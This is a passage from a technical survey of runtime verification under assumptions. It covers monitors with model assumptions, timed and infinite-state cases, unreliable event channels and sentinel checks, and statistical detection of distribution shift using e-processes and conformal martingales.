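Cimatti and colleagues tested the method on 55 specification patterns, a standard catalogue of temporal formulas drawn from practical requirements. For each pattern, they generated one monitor with no assumption and one that assumed a variable s would be true for at most two separate stretches. They call this a fairness assumption, but in the terms used here it is a safety assumption, because the start of a third stretch violates it.

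Eight of the patterns became monitorable, including "every p is followed by s", which has the same form as the request property. Once the second stretch of s has ended, the assumption rules out any further s, so the next p makes the verdict "false".

To measure how much earlier the verdicts came, they generated 500 random traces of 50 states each and counted the states before each monitor reached a conclusive verdict. The assumption led to an earlier verdict on at least one trace for 15 patterns, including the eight above, and on none for the other 40. Only five of the 15 had earlier verdicts on more than 50 of the 500 traces. The benefit of an assumption can range from large to none depending on the property, so it is worth testing each pair of assumption and property before adding the checker.

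All of these traces satisfied the assumption by construction, so the experiment measured the benefit of a true assumption, not how well the monitor detects a false one. A later experiment by Cimatti and colleagues, on systems with unbounded variables, came closer to testing detection. They chose an assumption that would drive the monitor to "out-of-model", but reported only running times and that five algorithms returned the same verdicts. A direct test would break the assumption at a known event and count the events until the alarm. This test would be most informative when some variables are hidden, because the theory already predicts that a safety assumption with full observation will raise an alarm at the first refuting prefix.

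Their other finite-state example models a small bottling line. A belt carries bottles through three positions, and the line adds one ingredient at position 0 and another at position 1. The property requires that any bottle at position 2 contain both. A fault that the monitor cannot observe may prevent an ingredient from being added. In their trace, the fault occurs at state 4. With the model as its assumption, the monitor returns "false" at state 6, while the bottle is still at position 0. Without the model, it returns "false" at state 10, when the bottle has reached position 2. This four-state lead is not an average, because a model checker found the trace by searching for one where the assumption helps.

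The early verdict depends on the belt delivering the bottle. Tian's description of the model requires the belt to move infinitely often. If the belt stops for good at state 7, the bottle never reaches position 2 and the run satisfies the property, but the monitor will keep returning "false". No out-of-model verdict will correct it, because the belt could always start again.

Acting on the verdict can break the assumption too. Cimatti and colleagues suggest that a recovery process could take the faulty bottle off the line and skip its remaining filling steps. But according to Tian, the model rules out bottles that suddenly disappear. Since the monitor observes which positions hold a bottle, the removal would produce an out-of-model verdict even though the line is working as its operators intended. The model therefore has to include whatever the operators may do in response to a verdict.

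### Model checking the monitor

Cimatti and colleagues prove that the algorithm computes the verdicts as defined, but a program that implements it may still contain mistakes. NuRV can export a monitor as a model, which nuXmv can check against every possible run instead of a sample. For example, nuXmv can check that a run satisfies the property if the monitor ever returns "true" and violates it if the monitor ever returns "false".

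As printed, these formulas don't mention the assumption. If a monitor relies on an assumption, the formulas hold only on the runs that the assumption allows. For example, the request monitor from the first section would fail the check on unrestricted runs. The designer should combine the monitor with the assumption before running this check.

A second check tests whether the assumption helps the monitor reach a verdict earlier. It compares a monitor that uses the assumption with one that does not, and searches for a run on which only the first has reached a conclusive verdict. The designer can add a counter to search for a lead of at least ten steps. The paper's formula counts "out-of-model" as a conclusive verdict, which makes the check too easy to pass. An assumption that never produces an earlier "true" or "false" still passes if some run violates it before the other monitor reaches a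 verdict. It is better to exclude out-of-model verdicts.

The same technique can find violations that the checker misses. This time the model must include runs that violate the assumption, and the monitor must receive only what it will observe in operation. The model checker tests whether every violating run eventually produces an out-of-model verdict and, if not, returns a run that the monitor would never report. On the bottling line, the belt stops forever in one such run. The designer can then add a deadline for the next movement or make another variable observable, and repeat the check.

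### Clocks and uncertain time stamps

A transition system that only counts steps cannot express "within ten seconds". *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* therefore represents the assumption as a timed automaton, a state machine with clocks that its transitions can test and reset. The observations may be uncertain in time as well as in content. Each consists of a formula, a time interval, and a limit on the number of matching events. For example, an observation can be that exactly one *a* event occurred between times 6 and 7.

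In the paper's example from the first section, the monitor returns "true" at time 16 although it cannot observe the relevant event, b. The property requires an a within the first 10 time units and no b within the first 20. The assumption is that no b occurs during the first time unit or within 10 units after any a. The monitor learns of an a at time 0, another between 6 and 7, and a third between 15 and 16. The first a rules out b until time 10, the second until at least time 16, and the third until at least time 25. These periods overlap and cover the first 20 units, which justifies the verdict.

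If a b nevertheless occurs at time 12, it violates both the property and the assumption. The monitor still returns "true" at time 16, and no later observation will reveal the mistake, because nothing the monitor receives shows whether b occurred. The verdict here depends entirely on the assumption about b, so that assumption needs support from outside the monitor, such as a test of the component that emits b.

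The algorithm again tracks possible states, but a state now includes exact clock values, so there are infinitely many. The program groups them into zones, which are sets of clock values defined by limits on single clocks and on the differences between clocks. It keeps one collection of zones for the assumption alone, one for the assumption combined with the property, and one for the assumption combined with the property's negation. It tests the first collection for an out-of-model verdict before it tests the others. The current time is a separate input, so if a timer calls the monitor, a missed deadline can change the verdict even when no event arrives.

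The number of zones can grow exponentially with the number of observations, even if the monitor observes every event, and it also depends on the time stamps. This makes the response time hard to bound in advance. The paper's prototype, which builds on the timed-automata tool UPPAAL, covers three small cases: a sequence of tasks, a conveyor belt and a job-shop schedule. A designer with a hard limit on response time should time the monitor on the longest and least certain observation sequences the system is likely to produce.

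### Variables without bounds

Binary decision diagrams no longer work when the assumption contains real or unbounded integer variables. Cimatti and colleagues replace the diagrams with formulas over these variables and use a solver to determine whether any state satisfies a given formula. Their example is a water tank with a heater. The temperature starts at 0 and must stay between 0 and 100. While the heater is on, the temperature rises by 10 to 20 degrees per step, or remains at 100 if it is already there. While the heater is off, the temperature falls by 10 to 20 degrees per step, or remains at 0. Only a fault turns the heater off, and a fault is permanent. The monitor observes the temperature and the command to switch the heater on, and checks the property that every such command eventually leads to 100 degrees.

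Suppose the command comes at the start and the readings are 0, 20 and 10. The fall shows that the heater has gone off, so a fault has occurred and the temperature will never reach 100. The monitor returns "false" at the third reading, whereas an assumption-free monitor could never return a verdict. If a technician then repairs the heater and the next reading is 20, the verdict becomes "out-of-model", because the model has no repairs and so no allowed run fits the readings.

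The printed model also contains a mistake that can produce a wrong verdict for a healthy tank. Suppose the temperature rises by 19 degrees per step, well within the permitted rate, giving readings of 0, 19, 38, 57, 76 and 95. With the heater on, the model requires a rise of at least 10 degrees, which from 95 would exceed the maximum of 100. It allows the temperature to stay at 100 only if it is already there, so the model has no next state with the heater on. The only explanation left in the model is that a fault has turned the heater off, and the monitor returns "false". One step later the tank reaches 100 degrees, and the verdict changes to "out-of-model".

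The algorithm is correct throughout this run, since both verdicts follow from the assumption as written. The designer can repair the model by allowing any heating step that starts above 90 degrees to end at 100. As the order of the two verdicts shows, a state with no permitted successor does not produce an alarm as long as some other explanation fits the observations, and this could happen in other models too. Here the other explanation was a fault that never happened. Simulating normal operation against the model before deployment would catch such errors.

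Larger variables also make each verdict take more computation. The simplest algorithm sends the entire trace to a model checker at every event, so the problem it must solve grows with the trace. A second version keeps only the current belief sets, but it must remove the old variables from the formulas at each step, and the formulas may grow without limit. The fastest version first searches for an allowed continuation of limited length. Finding one proves that the belief set is not empty. If the search fails, the algorithm calls a slower, more complete method. If the limited search always finds a continuation where one exists, the slower method runs at most twice on any trace, once for each set that becomes empty.

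On a laptop, optimised versions of the first two algorithms took 2.3 and 13 seconds to check the tank's three readings against two properties (the second allows at most seven steps to reach 100). The third algorithm took 0.9 seconds, or about 0.15 seconds per reading for each property. On medium-length traces of a more complicated pattern, the third algorithm was about ten times as fast as the second, which was about ten times as fast as the first. Cimatti and colleagues suggest such monitors for systems that report infrequently, such as planetary explorers, and these timings support that choice.

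Tian notes that monitoring infinite-state systems is undecidable in general, so no algorithm, however optimised, can return the correct verdict in every case. A designer therefore needs to set a time limit for each verdict, and a timeout is not evidence that the assumption still holds. The checker may also contain bugs. Fondazione Bruno Kessler reports that version 1.9.1 of NuRV fixed a serious bug in the infinite-state algorithm that had caused wrong outputs for some rare properties.

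### Continuous motion

Hybrid systems combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. One example is a car whose controller chooses an acceleration several times a second. Engineers can prove that a model of the car never reaches a dangerous state, but the proof covers the real car only while it behaves like the model. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed *ModelPlex* (2014) to check at run time whether the real system matches its model.

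ModelPlex uses a theorem prover to derive from the model an arithmetic condition on two successive measurements. If the condition holds, the model has a run that leads from the first measurement to the second. The theorem prover does the difficult reasoning before deployment, so the monitor only has to evaluate the condition. A similar condition tests each controller decision before it takes effect, so that a safe action can replace a bad one.

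Suppose a modelled car brakes at exactly 4 m/s². From 20 m/s, it should slow to 18 m/s and cover 9.5 metres in half a second. A measured speed of 18.6 m/s, perhaps caused by a wet road, fails the check, but so does 18.01 m/s, which may be sensor noise. A usable model therefore has to allow a range of braking rates, and the engineers have to repeat the safety proof for the whole range. The proof may fail if the range is too wide, and the monitor will raise alarms on an ordinary drive if it is too narrow.

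ModelPlex needs no belief sets because it assumes the whole relevant state is measured. This also makes the absence of an alarm more informative than under partial observation. If every pair of consecutive measurements passes, the pairs join into one run of the model, and the safety proof applies to that run. This guarantee depends on the measurements being exact, as the original method assumes.

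### Assumptions about a neural network's outputs

A camera-based controller adds another problem, because nobody can write down a usable transition system for the neural network that interprets the images. Păsăreanu, Mangal, Gopinath and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, leave the network out of the model. Their case study is an aircraft taxiing along a runway while a network estimates its position relative to the centre line. Their method takes a safety property and a model of the rest of the system, and generates the weakest sufficient assumption, which contains every sequence of network outputs that keeps the modelled aircraft safe.

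A monitor can check this assumption from the outputs alone, because the estimates determine the steering commands and the model determines where those commands could take the aircraft. Since the assumption is the weakest one, the monitor raises no alarm about a sequence that is safe in the model, even if some of its estimates are wrong.

This means that the designer has to justify the model of the aircraft instead of the network. If a crosswind pushes the real aircraft further than the model allows, the aircraft can still leave the runway under a permitted sequence of estimates, and a checker that receives only the estimates will raise no alarm. A designer who relies on the generated assumption therefore also has to check the motion model, and the monitor needs a position measurement from a source other than the network to do this.

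## Checking that the monitor sees what it is supposed to see

Suppose a server receives a request, acknowledges it, then receives and acknowledges a second one. The network drops the first acknowledgement before it reaches the monitor, so the monitor records request, request, acknowledgement. Under the assumption about repeated requests, the monitor returns "false" at the second request and "out-of-model" at the acknowledgement. It returns these verdicts because its input is missing an acknowledgement, even though the server answered both requests and never violated the assumption.

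Every exact check assumes that events arrive complete, in order and correctly labelled, but real channels often don't deliver them that way. Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister (2021), in *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?*, report that data from the Mars Science Laboratory rover arrive out of order, with some low-priority messages days late. Even a processor's dedicated debugging interface may lose data during a burst of events. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, note that gaps in a drone's telemetry can cause spurious readings, so engineers have to tune the monitor by hand.

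The monitor can rarely check its input exactly because it has no copy of the original events to compare it with. It can instead use sentinel checks, which take little computation and test a condition that must hold if the input is sound.

### What a sentinel check proves

A failed test refutes an assumption only if every run that satisfies the assumption would pass the test. Suppose the sender numbers its messages, and number 7 arrives straight after number 5. This refutes "messages arrive complete and in order" but not "every message arrives eventually", because number 6 may still be on its way. A checker for the weaker assumption can raise a justified alarm only if the assumption also limits the delay, and for the rover that limit would have to be several days.

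A passed test proves only that the condition it tested held. A run can pass the test and still violate the assumption, and repeated passes are no evidence about such runs. Adding a different kind of sentinel may catch some of them, but running the same one more often does not.

### Sequence numbers, heartbeats and counts

With sequence numbers, a gap means a message is lost or late, a repeated number means a duplicate, and a number lower than the last one means messages arrived out of order. The checker stores only the highest number so far and a list of the missing ones.

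Sequence numbering cannot detect the loss of an event that never received a number, perhaps because nobody instrumented that part of the code or because a queue overflowed before the numbering step. The sender should therefore number each event as close to its origin as possible. Short counters can also miss losses. An eight-bit counter starts again after 256 messages, so the loss of exactly 256 in a row leaves no gap. The loss of the last messages in a run also goes undetected, because no later number arrives to show the gap.

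The size of a gap also shows how many events are missing, so the checker can insert that many empty observations and keep the rest aligned. After an unnoticed loss, the belief-set algorithm from the previous section matches observations to the wrong steps. Gaps can also test assumptions about the channel. *A Uniform Framework for Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems with Unreliable Sensors* (2022) uses a temporal-logic formula to state that each channel loses at most a fixed number of messages in a row. If each channel has its own numbering, a longer gap refutes this assumption once the missing messages can no longer just be late.

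A heartbeat is a message that a component sends at fixed intervals, even when it has nothing to report. If we assume that a heartbeat leaves every second and takes at most two seconds to arrive, then a gap of more than three seconds between arrivals shows that the assumption is false. A monitor at the far end of the link cannot determine from the gap whether the component or the link has failed. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) treats a crash without recovery as a case of message loss.

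Heartbeats miss selective failures. The thread that sends heartbeats may keep running while the thread that reports events hangs, or a filter may discard one type of event and let the heartbeats through. If each heartbeat carries the number of the latest event, the monitor can also detect events lost at the end of a run, when no later event would reveal the gap. For example, if a heartbeat carries the number 812 and the last event the monitor received was 809, three events are missing or late. The number does not reveal a hung reporting thread, because that thread's counter stops too.

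If the stream is finite, the sender can end it with a count of the events it sent. Comparing this count with the number of events received checks the whole stream, including the last events, but only when the run is over. The comparison doesn't detect reordered events, and it misses a lost event if another event is duplicated.

### Comparing two sources

An event can arrive on time with the right number and still have the wrong content. To detect this, a checker can compare two sources, such as a payment log and the bank's statement. In the taxiing example, it can compare the network's estimate of the distance from the centre line with a satellite position. The comparison can expose wrong values, wrong labels and events missing from one source. It misses any error that both sources share, for example when the log and the statement come from the same faulty file. A disagreement also does not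 show which source is wrong.

The checker needs a tolerance that follows from the assumption. If two sources each report position to within one metre, their readings can differ by two metres while the assumption holds, so an alarm at a one-metre difference would not show that it had failed. With a two-metre threshold, however, one source can be wrong by up to three metres without an alarm if the other is wrong by one metre in the same direction.

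Two accurate sources can disagree about the order of events. In *What Packets May Come*, Bhargavan, Chandra and colleagues warn that a monitor outside a network device cannot simply follow the device's inputs and outputs. An incoming packet may pass the monitor just before an outgoing one, even though the device sent the outgoing packet before it received the incoming one. The monitor then records an output that appears to respond to an input the device had not yet received. A comparison of two sources should accept either order for events that are closer together than the travel time between the sources.

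### Probes with a known answer

A probe is an artificial event whose correct record the checker knows in advance. To test a log of file operations, the checker can delete a dummy file and look for a single entry labelled "delete" with the right file name. If the entry is missing, the log has lost the event, and if it is labelled "read", the log has mislabelled it. A labelling error would matter just as much in the action log of a language-model agent.

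If a channel loses each event independently with probability 5%, the chance that n probes all arrive is 0.95ⁿ. That is 5.1% for 58 probes and 4.8% for 59, so 59 probes give a 95% chance of losing at least one. The same chance requires 299 probes at a loss rate of 1% and 2,995 at 0.1%, or roughly three divided by the rate. A channel with a loss rate of 5% or more would deliver all 59 probes less than one time in twenty, but if all 59 arrive, that does not mean there is a 95% probability that the loss rate is below 5%.

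The calculation fails if losses come in bursts. Suppose the 5% loss is one three-minute outage in each hour. A checker that sends all 59 probes within one second has about a 5% chance of hitting the outage, while one that sends a probe every minute is certain to hit it.

It also fails if the channel treats probes differently from ordinary events. Kauffman and colleagues mention a protocol that guarantees delivery of high-priority messages but may lose low-priority ones. If the probes have high priority, all 59 will arrive however many ordinary events are lost, and sending more probes would not help. Smaller differences matter too. If the channel loses 5% of ordinary events but only 0.5% of probes, perhaps because the probes are shorter, the chance of losing at least one of 59 probes falls from 95% to 26%.

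Probes should therefore enter the system where ordinary events do, at random times, and have the same types, sizes and priorities as ordinary events. They cannot match perfectly when events have real consequences. For example, some component has to stop a dummy payment before it moves money, so the path beyond that component remains untested. The monitor must also exclude the dummy payment from its counters, or the test will disturb the property it is meant to protect.

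Sequence numbers avoid most of this, because every ordinary event then also tests for loss. A channel that independently loses 5% of events has the same 95% chance of losing at least one of 59 ordinary events, and the next event to arrive will reveal the gap. I would use sequence numbers to detect loss wherever the sender can add them, and use probes only to check labels and the stages before numbering.

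### Finding blind spots before deployment

People who list a monitor's blind spots by hand will probably miss some. Sokolsky and colleagues describe how to derive the blind spots by comparing two state machines. Their contract, "if A then G, and if not A then alarm", where A is the assumption and G the guarantee, requires a monitor for A, which they build from the code that reads the component's input.

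A tool first replaces each call to an input routine with a transition labelled by the type of value the call returns, and removes the rest of the code. The two travel-distance calculators from the first section yield the same loop, which reads a whole number and then two decimal numbers. The developer then adds conditions on the values, mostly by hand: the time is never negative and never decreases, latitude lies between −90 and 90, and longitude lies between −180 and 180. At run time, the resulting monitor raises an alarm when a value breaks one of these conditions.

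Before deployment, the developer makes an extended version of this machine that includes the input library's effects. The number-by-number calculator's input routine skips line breaks, while the line-by-line calculator's routine ignores anything after the third number on a line. The two extended machines therefore differ, although the monitors that run alongside the programs are identical.

The developer can now compare the extended machine with the contract's description of valid input. If the extended machine accepts everything the contract allows, valid input will never cause an alarm. Both calculators pass this test. The blind spots are the inputs that the contract rejects but the extended machine accepts. Formally, they are the difference between two languages, where a machine's language is the set of traces it accepts.

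For both calculators, this difference contains input without line breaks, which harms only the line-by-line program. For the line-by-line program, it also contains input with an added altitude, which the program correctly ignores. In the number-by-number program, the conditions on values usually expose the added field. For example, if two points have the times 100 and 101 and an altitude of 430 metres, the program reads 430 as the second point's time and 101 as its latitude, which is out of range.

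The difference shows which deviations will go undetected, but not which of them do harm, a question that Sokolsky and colleagues say seems harder. They report no experiments and leave automatic analysis of the difference to future work.

Any monitor built from the program's own code also cannot recognize an event as out of place, because the program reads whatever comes next in the input as the value due at that point. Only the conditions on values can cause an alarm.

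Sokolsky and colleagues suggest an end-of-stream count as a remedy for missing line breaks, but if the supplier removes every line break, the count ends up on the same long line as the points. The line-by-line program then discards it with everything else after the first point. The checker must therefore raise an alarm if the input ends without a count or with a wrong one. Another option is to put the monitor inside the input library, where it receives the raw stream. This removes the blind spots that the library creates, but the engineers then need to know in detail how the library works.

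### Verdicts that survive an unreliable channel

When the sentinels show that a channel loses or reorders events and the channel cannot be repaired, some verdicts are still reliable. Kauffman and colleagues call a verdict trustworthy if, whenever the monitor reaches it on the received events, it would also have reached it on the original ones. They assume that the designer knows what kinds of errors the channel introduces, but that the monitor cannot detect where they occurred. The table lists the verdicts that remain trustworthy under this definition for properties from earlier sections.

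| Property | Channel loses events | Channel repeats events | Channel reorders events |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good state eventually occurs | true | all | all |
| The bad state never occurs | false | all | all |
| At most five retries | false | inconclusive | all |
| No unregistering before a notification | none | all | inconclusive |
| Payments never outnumber invoices | none | none | none |

When a channel loses events, a verdict of "false" is trustworthy only if no additional events could have made the run acceptable. A bad state is a violation regardless of which events were lost. But if a component seems to have unregistered without a notification, the channel may have lost the notification, so "false" is not trustworthy. "Inconclusive" is not trustworthy for any property in the table, because a lost event may have settled the verdict.

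Kauffman and colleagues prove that if the channel can change any event into any other, no verdict is trustworthy unless it is the only one the monitor can ever return. They also prove that a verdict that is trustworthy despite one error is trustworthy despite any number of errors. Reducing the loss rate from 5% to 0.01% therefore does not make an untrustworthy verdict trustworthy, although the verdict will be wrong less often.

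By their reordering theorem, a conclusive verdict remains valid when events change order only if the property depends purely on which events occur. This condition is too strict. A conclusive verdict on the retry limit also remains valid, because the limit depends on the number of retries, which reordering does not change.

To find out how many practical requirements can still be monitored over an imperfect channel, the article classifies the patterns in a survey of specifications by Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, considering only requirements that apply to the whole run. Patterns such as "never" and "always" make up 37.2% of these and keep at least one trustworthy verdict when events go missing. The article assigns another 56.8% to rules about which event must come first, which tolerate only repeated events, and the last 5.9% to response rules such as "every request is followed by an acknowledgement",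 which no monitor can decide even over a perfect channel.

The last two figures appear to be swapped, because response rules were by far the most common pattern in the original survey. If so, only about 43% of the requirements can be monitored over any of these unreliable channels, instead of 94%. Adding a deadline makes a response rule monitorable, but it doesn't protect the rule against loss. A lost answer then causes a false alarm, and a lost request can hide a missed deadline.

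Designers who know more about their channel can often rely on more verdicts. For example, if only low-priority messages can disappear, a property that depends on high-priority ones may be unaffected. Kauffman and colleagues give an algorithm that tests whether a channel's errors can change a particular monitor's verdicts. From each state the monitor can reach, the algorithm follows a short sequence of events and the version altered by the channel, then extends both with the same further events. If the two ever lead to different verdicts, the property is not safe on that channel. When each error affects only one or two events, the running time is close to linear in the number of states.

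It also helps to know where events are missing. Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer (2020), in *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams*, consider a program that steps through a collection and must not fetch the next item after the collection has changed. Their monitor receives a count in place of each group of dropped events, tracks every state the run could be in, and reports a violation only if all of those states are violations. If it receives "create, two dropped events, update, next", it reports a violation, because fetching after the update breaks the rule whatever the dropped events were.

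In another of their examples, the run violates the rule twice, but both updates are among the dropped events. The monitor receives "create, next, two dropped, next, next, two dropped" and cannot determine whether a violation occurred. Without the counts of dropped events, it would receive only a creation and three fetches, which look like a run that obeys the rule. Recording the gaps therefore matters most when the monitor has found no violation.

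Handling reordering and loss together takes a lot of computation. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* presents a prototype that accepts messages in any order, and reports that combining this with an expressive specification language greatly reduces performance. The prototype can monitor systems that generate hundreds of events per second, or several thousand if the properties do not refer to data values. For a faster system, the designer can sort the events by sequence number before they reach the monitor, but this delays every verdict by the time spent waiting for late messages.

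## Statistical checks for learned components and distributions

A monitor can receive every event, in order and correctly labelled, and still depend on an assumption that no exact checker can test. This is usual when the system contains a learned component such as a neural network. The monitor then relies on the inputs in operation resembling the training data, or on the network still performing as it did on its designers' test data, for example with a perception error below 5%.

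Both are claims about probabilities, like the earlier assumption that a network loses 1% of its messages, so neither has a refuting prefix. A claim about a fixed batch can have one. For example, the 51st error refutes "at most 50 of the first 1,000 images are misclassified", if the monitor learns the right answers. But a monitor usually relies on the neural network being right about the next image, which the batch limit does not cover.

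The designer has to choose a false-alarm rate, the highest acceptable probability of an alarm when the assumption is true. The probability that the assumption is true after an alarm can be much higher. Suppose one deployment in 1,000 has a faulty network, and a test with a false-alarm rate of 1% catches every faulty network. The test then raises about ten false alarms for every true one.

An out-of-envelope detector flags inputs or behaviour outside the range or distribution for which an assumption was justified. Some detectors compare each input with fixed limits, some accumulate evidence over many events, and some estimate the probability that an assumption holds.

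### Fixed ranges

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) describes how to find input regions where a network's behavior is proved. Its example is a set of networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network receives five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds. The method groups inputs that have the same correct advice, draws a region around each group, and uses a solver to try to prove that the network gives that advice everywhere in the region. It found 125 regions where the network always gives the expected advice and 52 where it never gives certain wrong advice.

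One region contains every input whose five normalised values differ from those of a central point by at most 0.28 in total. A run-time guard can check this with a few additions. An input that is off by 0.05 in each value lies inside the region, and one that is off by 0.06 in each lies outside. The network may still advise correctly on the second input, so an alarm shows only that the guarantee doesn't cover it. The guarantee concerns what the network outputs, and it is a hypothesis, based on the grouped examples, that the same advice is right throughout the region.

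Proved regions work poorly for images. As Păsăreanu and colleagues point out, a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible values, so a guard that accepted only images in proved regions would raise an alarm on nearly every one. Designers can instead set limits from observed data. For example, they can record the lowest and highest activation (output value) of each neuron in one layer over a set of validation images, then flag any later image that takes a neuron outside its range.

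If a new image comes from the same distribution as n validation images, a given neuron's value falls outside its recorded range with probability at most 2/(n + 1). With 10,000 validation images and 100 neurons, a range check may therefore flag up to 2% of ordinary images. It also misses unusual values within the range. If a neuron is always near 0 for one class and near 10 for another, a value of 5 passes even though it never occurred in validation. Separate ranges for each class reduce this problem.

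With a false-alarm rate of 1% per image, the monitor flags about ten of every thousand ordinary images. Widening its limits would reduce these false alarms but make it miss more unusual images. A long series of slightly odd images suggests that something has changed, even though a single odd image is often unimportant. To detect such a series, the monitor has to accumulate evidence across images.

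### Betting against an assumption

Suppose an operator learns after each image whether the network was right. The assumption is that the probability of an error never exceeds 5%, whatever has happened before. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against this assumption. Each error doubles her wealth, and each correct answer multiplies it by 18/19. If the error probability is exactly 5%, the average factor is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 18/19 = 1, so the game is fair. If it is lower, she loses on average. If her wealth becomes very large, either she has been extremely lucky or the assumption is false.

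By Ville's inequality, if the assumption is true, the probability that her wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Suppose she stops as soon as she has 1,000. Her average wealth cannot exceed the 1 she started with, so her probability of reaching 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. The bound holds over the whole run, however long it lasts, so the operator can look at the evidence after every event without weakening the bound.

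Statisticians call her wealth a test martingale if every bet is fair, and a test supermartingale if some bets are unfavourable. An e-process, which is more general, is a non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 under every distribution the assumption allows, at any stopping time chosen by a rule that uses only past events. The same inequality applies to e-processes.

How soon an alarm comes depends on how fast the logarithm of the wealth grows after the assumption fails. For a false-alarm bound of 0.001, the wealth must reach 1,000, whose natural logarithm is 6.91. If the logarithm grows by an average of 0.05 per event, the alarm takes about 6.91/0.05 = 138 events. In the example, an error rate of about 14% produces this growth. At an error rate of 10%, the growth is only 0.021 per event and the alarm takes about 335 events.

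| Average log-growth per event | Events until alarm, bound 0.05 | Bound 0.001 | Bound 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 691 | 1,382 |
| 0.02 | 150 | 345 | 691 |
| 0.05 | 60 | 138 | 276 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 69 | 138 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 14 | 28 |

Making the false-alarm bound a thousand times stricter, from 0.001 to 0.000001, only doubles the average delay. Halving the growth rate also doubles it, so choosing a better quantity to measure usually helps more than loosening the bound. At a 14% error rate, the delay has a standard deviation of about 60 events, so any fallback that depends on the alarm has to allow for longer delays than the average.

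### Ranks in place of errors

In many deployments, the monitor learns whether the network was right only weeks later, or never. A conformal test martingale can still work from the inputs alone. It turns each input into a score, such as the network's uncertainty about it, and ranks the score among earlier ones on a scale from 0 to 1. If the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same scores is equally likely, each new rank is as likely to be high as low. Each bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + η(rank − ½), where she chooses η, the size and direction of the bet, before she sees the score. Since the average rank is ½, her expected wealth stays the same. If scores start to rise, bets on high ranks tend to increase her wealth.

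The ranking can stop revealing a change as scores from the new distribution accumulate. If the distribution changes after 100 events, then 900 events later, nine tenths of the earlier scores come from the new distribution, and new scores look ordinary again. In *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove an impossibility result for this situation, where the change happens at a fixed time and the stream keeps growing.

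*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) builds on earlier work that instead ranks every score against a fixed reference set. New scores can't contaminate this set, but it is only a sample, so healthy inputs may have an average rank of 0.52 in it rather than 0.5. A gambler who noticed this would make money even if the inputs had not changed. The method therefore deducts from each bet an amount proportional to the possible error in the reference set. With 1,000 reference scores and 95% confidence, the standard band for this error is about 0.043, so a steady bet can make money only if the average rank moves by more than that.

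The false-alarm bound also depends on the confidence level. It becomes α + (1 − α)δ, where δ is the probability that the reference set is worse than the band allows. With α at 0.001 and δ at 0.05, the bound is 0.051. Setting both to 0.0005 brings it just below 0.001, but widens the band to 0.064 and raises the required evidence to 2,000.

*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) avoids the error band by using the exact probability of each rank given the earlier ranks. Suppose n reference scores divide the scale into n + 1 gaps. If c of the t test scores so far have fallen into a gap, the next one falls there with probability (c + 1)/(n + 1 + t), provided that all scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution. The resulting false-alarm bound holds on average over possible reference sets, so the false-alarm rate for a particular set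 can exceed it.

### Changes that come late

A gambler who bets throughout a long healthy period may have almost nothing left when the assumption fails. With the bets on errors above and a healthy error rate of 3%, the logarithm of her wealth falls by about 0.032 per event. If it then grows by 0.05 per event after 1,000 healthy events, she needs 633 events to recover her original stake and another 138 to reach 1,000 times that stake. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that the detection delay of standard conformal martingales can also grow in proportion to the time before the change.

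They and Liu and colleagues remedy this by dividing the initial stake among many gamblers, each of whom starts at a different event and keeps her share in cash until then. The shares add up to 1, so Ville's inequality still applies to the gamblers' total wealth. In Liu and colleagues' division, the gambler who starts at event 1,001 has a share of about 0.000014. She needs more growth to make up for her small share, but she has lost nothing during the healthy period. The table shows the results of this division in the example, for a bound of 0.001 and growth of 0.05.

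| Healthy events before the change | One gambler: events until alarm | Divided stake: events until alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 138 | 158 |
| 1,000 | 771 | 361 |
| 10,000 | 6,468 | 419 |

Simulations by Liu and colleagues show the same pattern in the measured delays. When the mean score rose by one standard deviation, the median delay of the earlier fixed-reference method grew from 24 events for an immediate change to 216 for a change after 4,000 healthy events. The new method's delay grew by only 2.2 to 3.8 events each time the healthy period became 2.7 times as long. When photographs suddenly became corrupted after 8,000 clean ones, the median delay was 51 events for the new method and 245 for the old. Liu and colleagues also prove that some growth with the logarithm of the healthy period is unavoidable for any detector that must bound the chance of ever raising a false alarm, even one that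 knows both distributions in advance.

A designer can avoid this growth in delay by accepting a weaker guarantee, one on the average run length, which is the mean number of events until a false alarm. Each gambler then starts with a full stake of 1. With growth of 0.05, an average run length of at least 1,000 events again means a delay of about 138 events, even for late changes. Raising the average run length to a million events doubles the delay to about 276. A detector with a finite average run length will eventually raise a false alarm, and Bhattacharyya and Ramdas warn that even when the average is long, the chance of a very early false alarm can be substantial. The average run length is a reasonable criterion if a person can dismiss a false alarm in a minute. If an alarm ends a mission, I would bound the probability of ever raising a false one.

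### Calibrated confidence

A sequential test measures the evidence against an assumption. A confidence monitor instead estimates the probability that the assumption holds at present, which is useful when a guarantee depends on several uncertain assumptions at once. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, combine such estimates in three steps:

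1. Verify the system under explicit assumptions, and write down the logical formula over them that is enough for safety, such as "the starting state is in the verified region and the vehicle moves as modelled".
2. Build a confidence monitor for each assumption and calibrate it.
3. Combine the monitors' outputs with a function that fits the formula.

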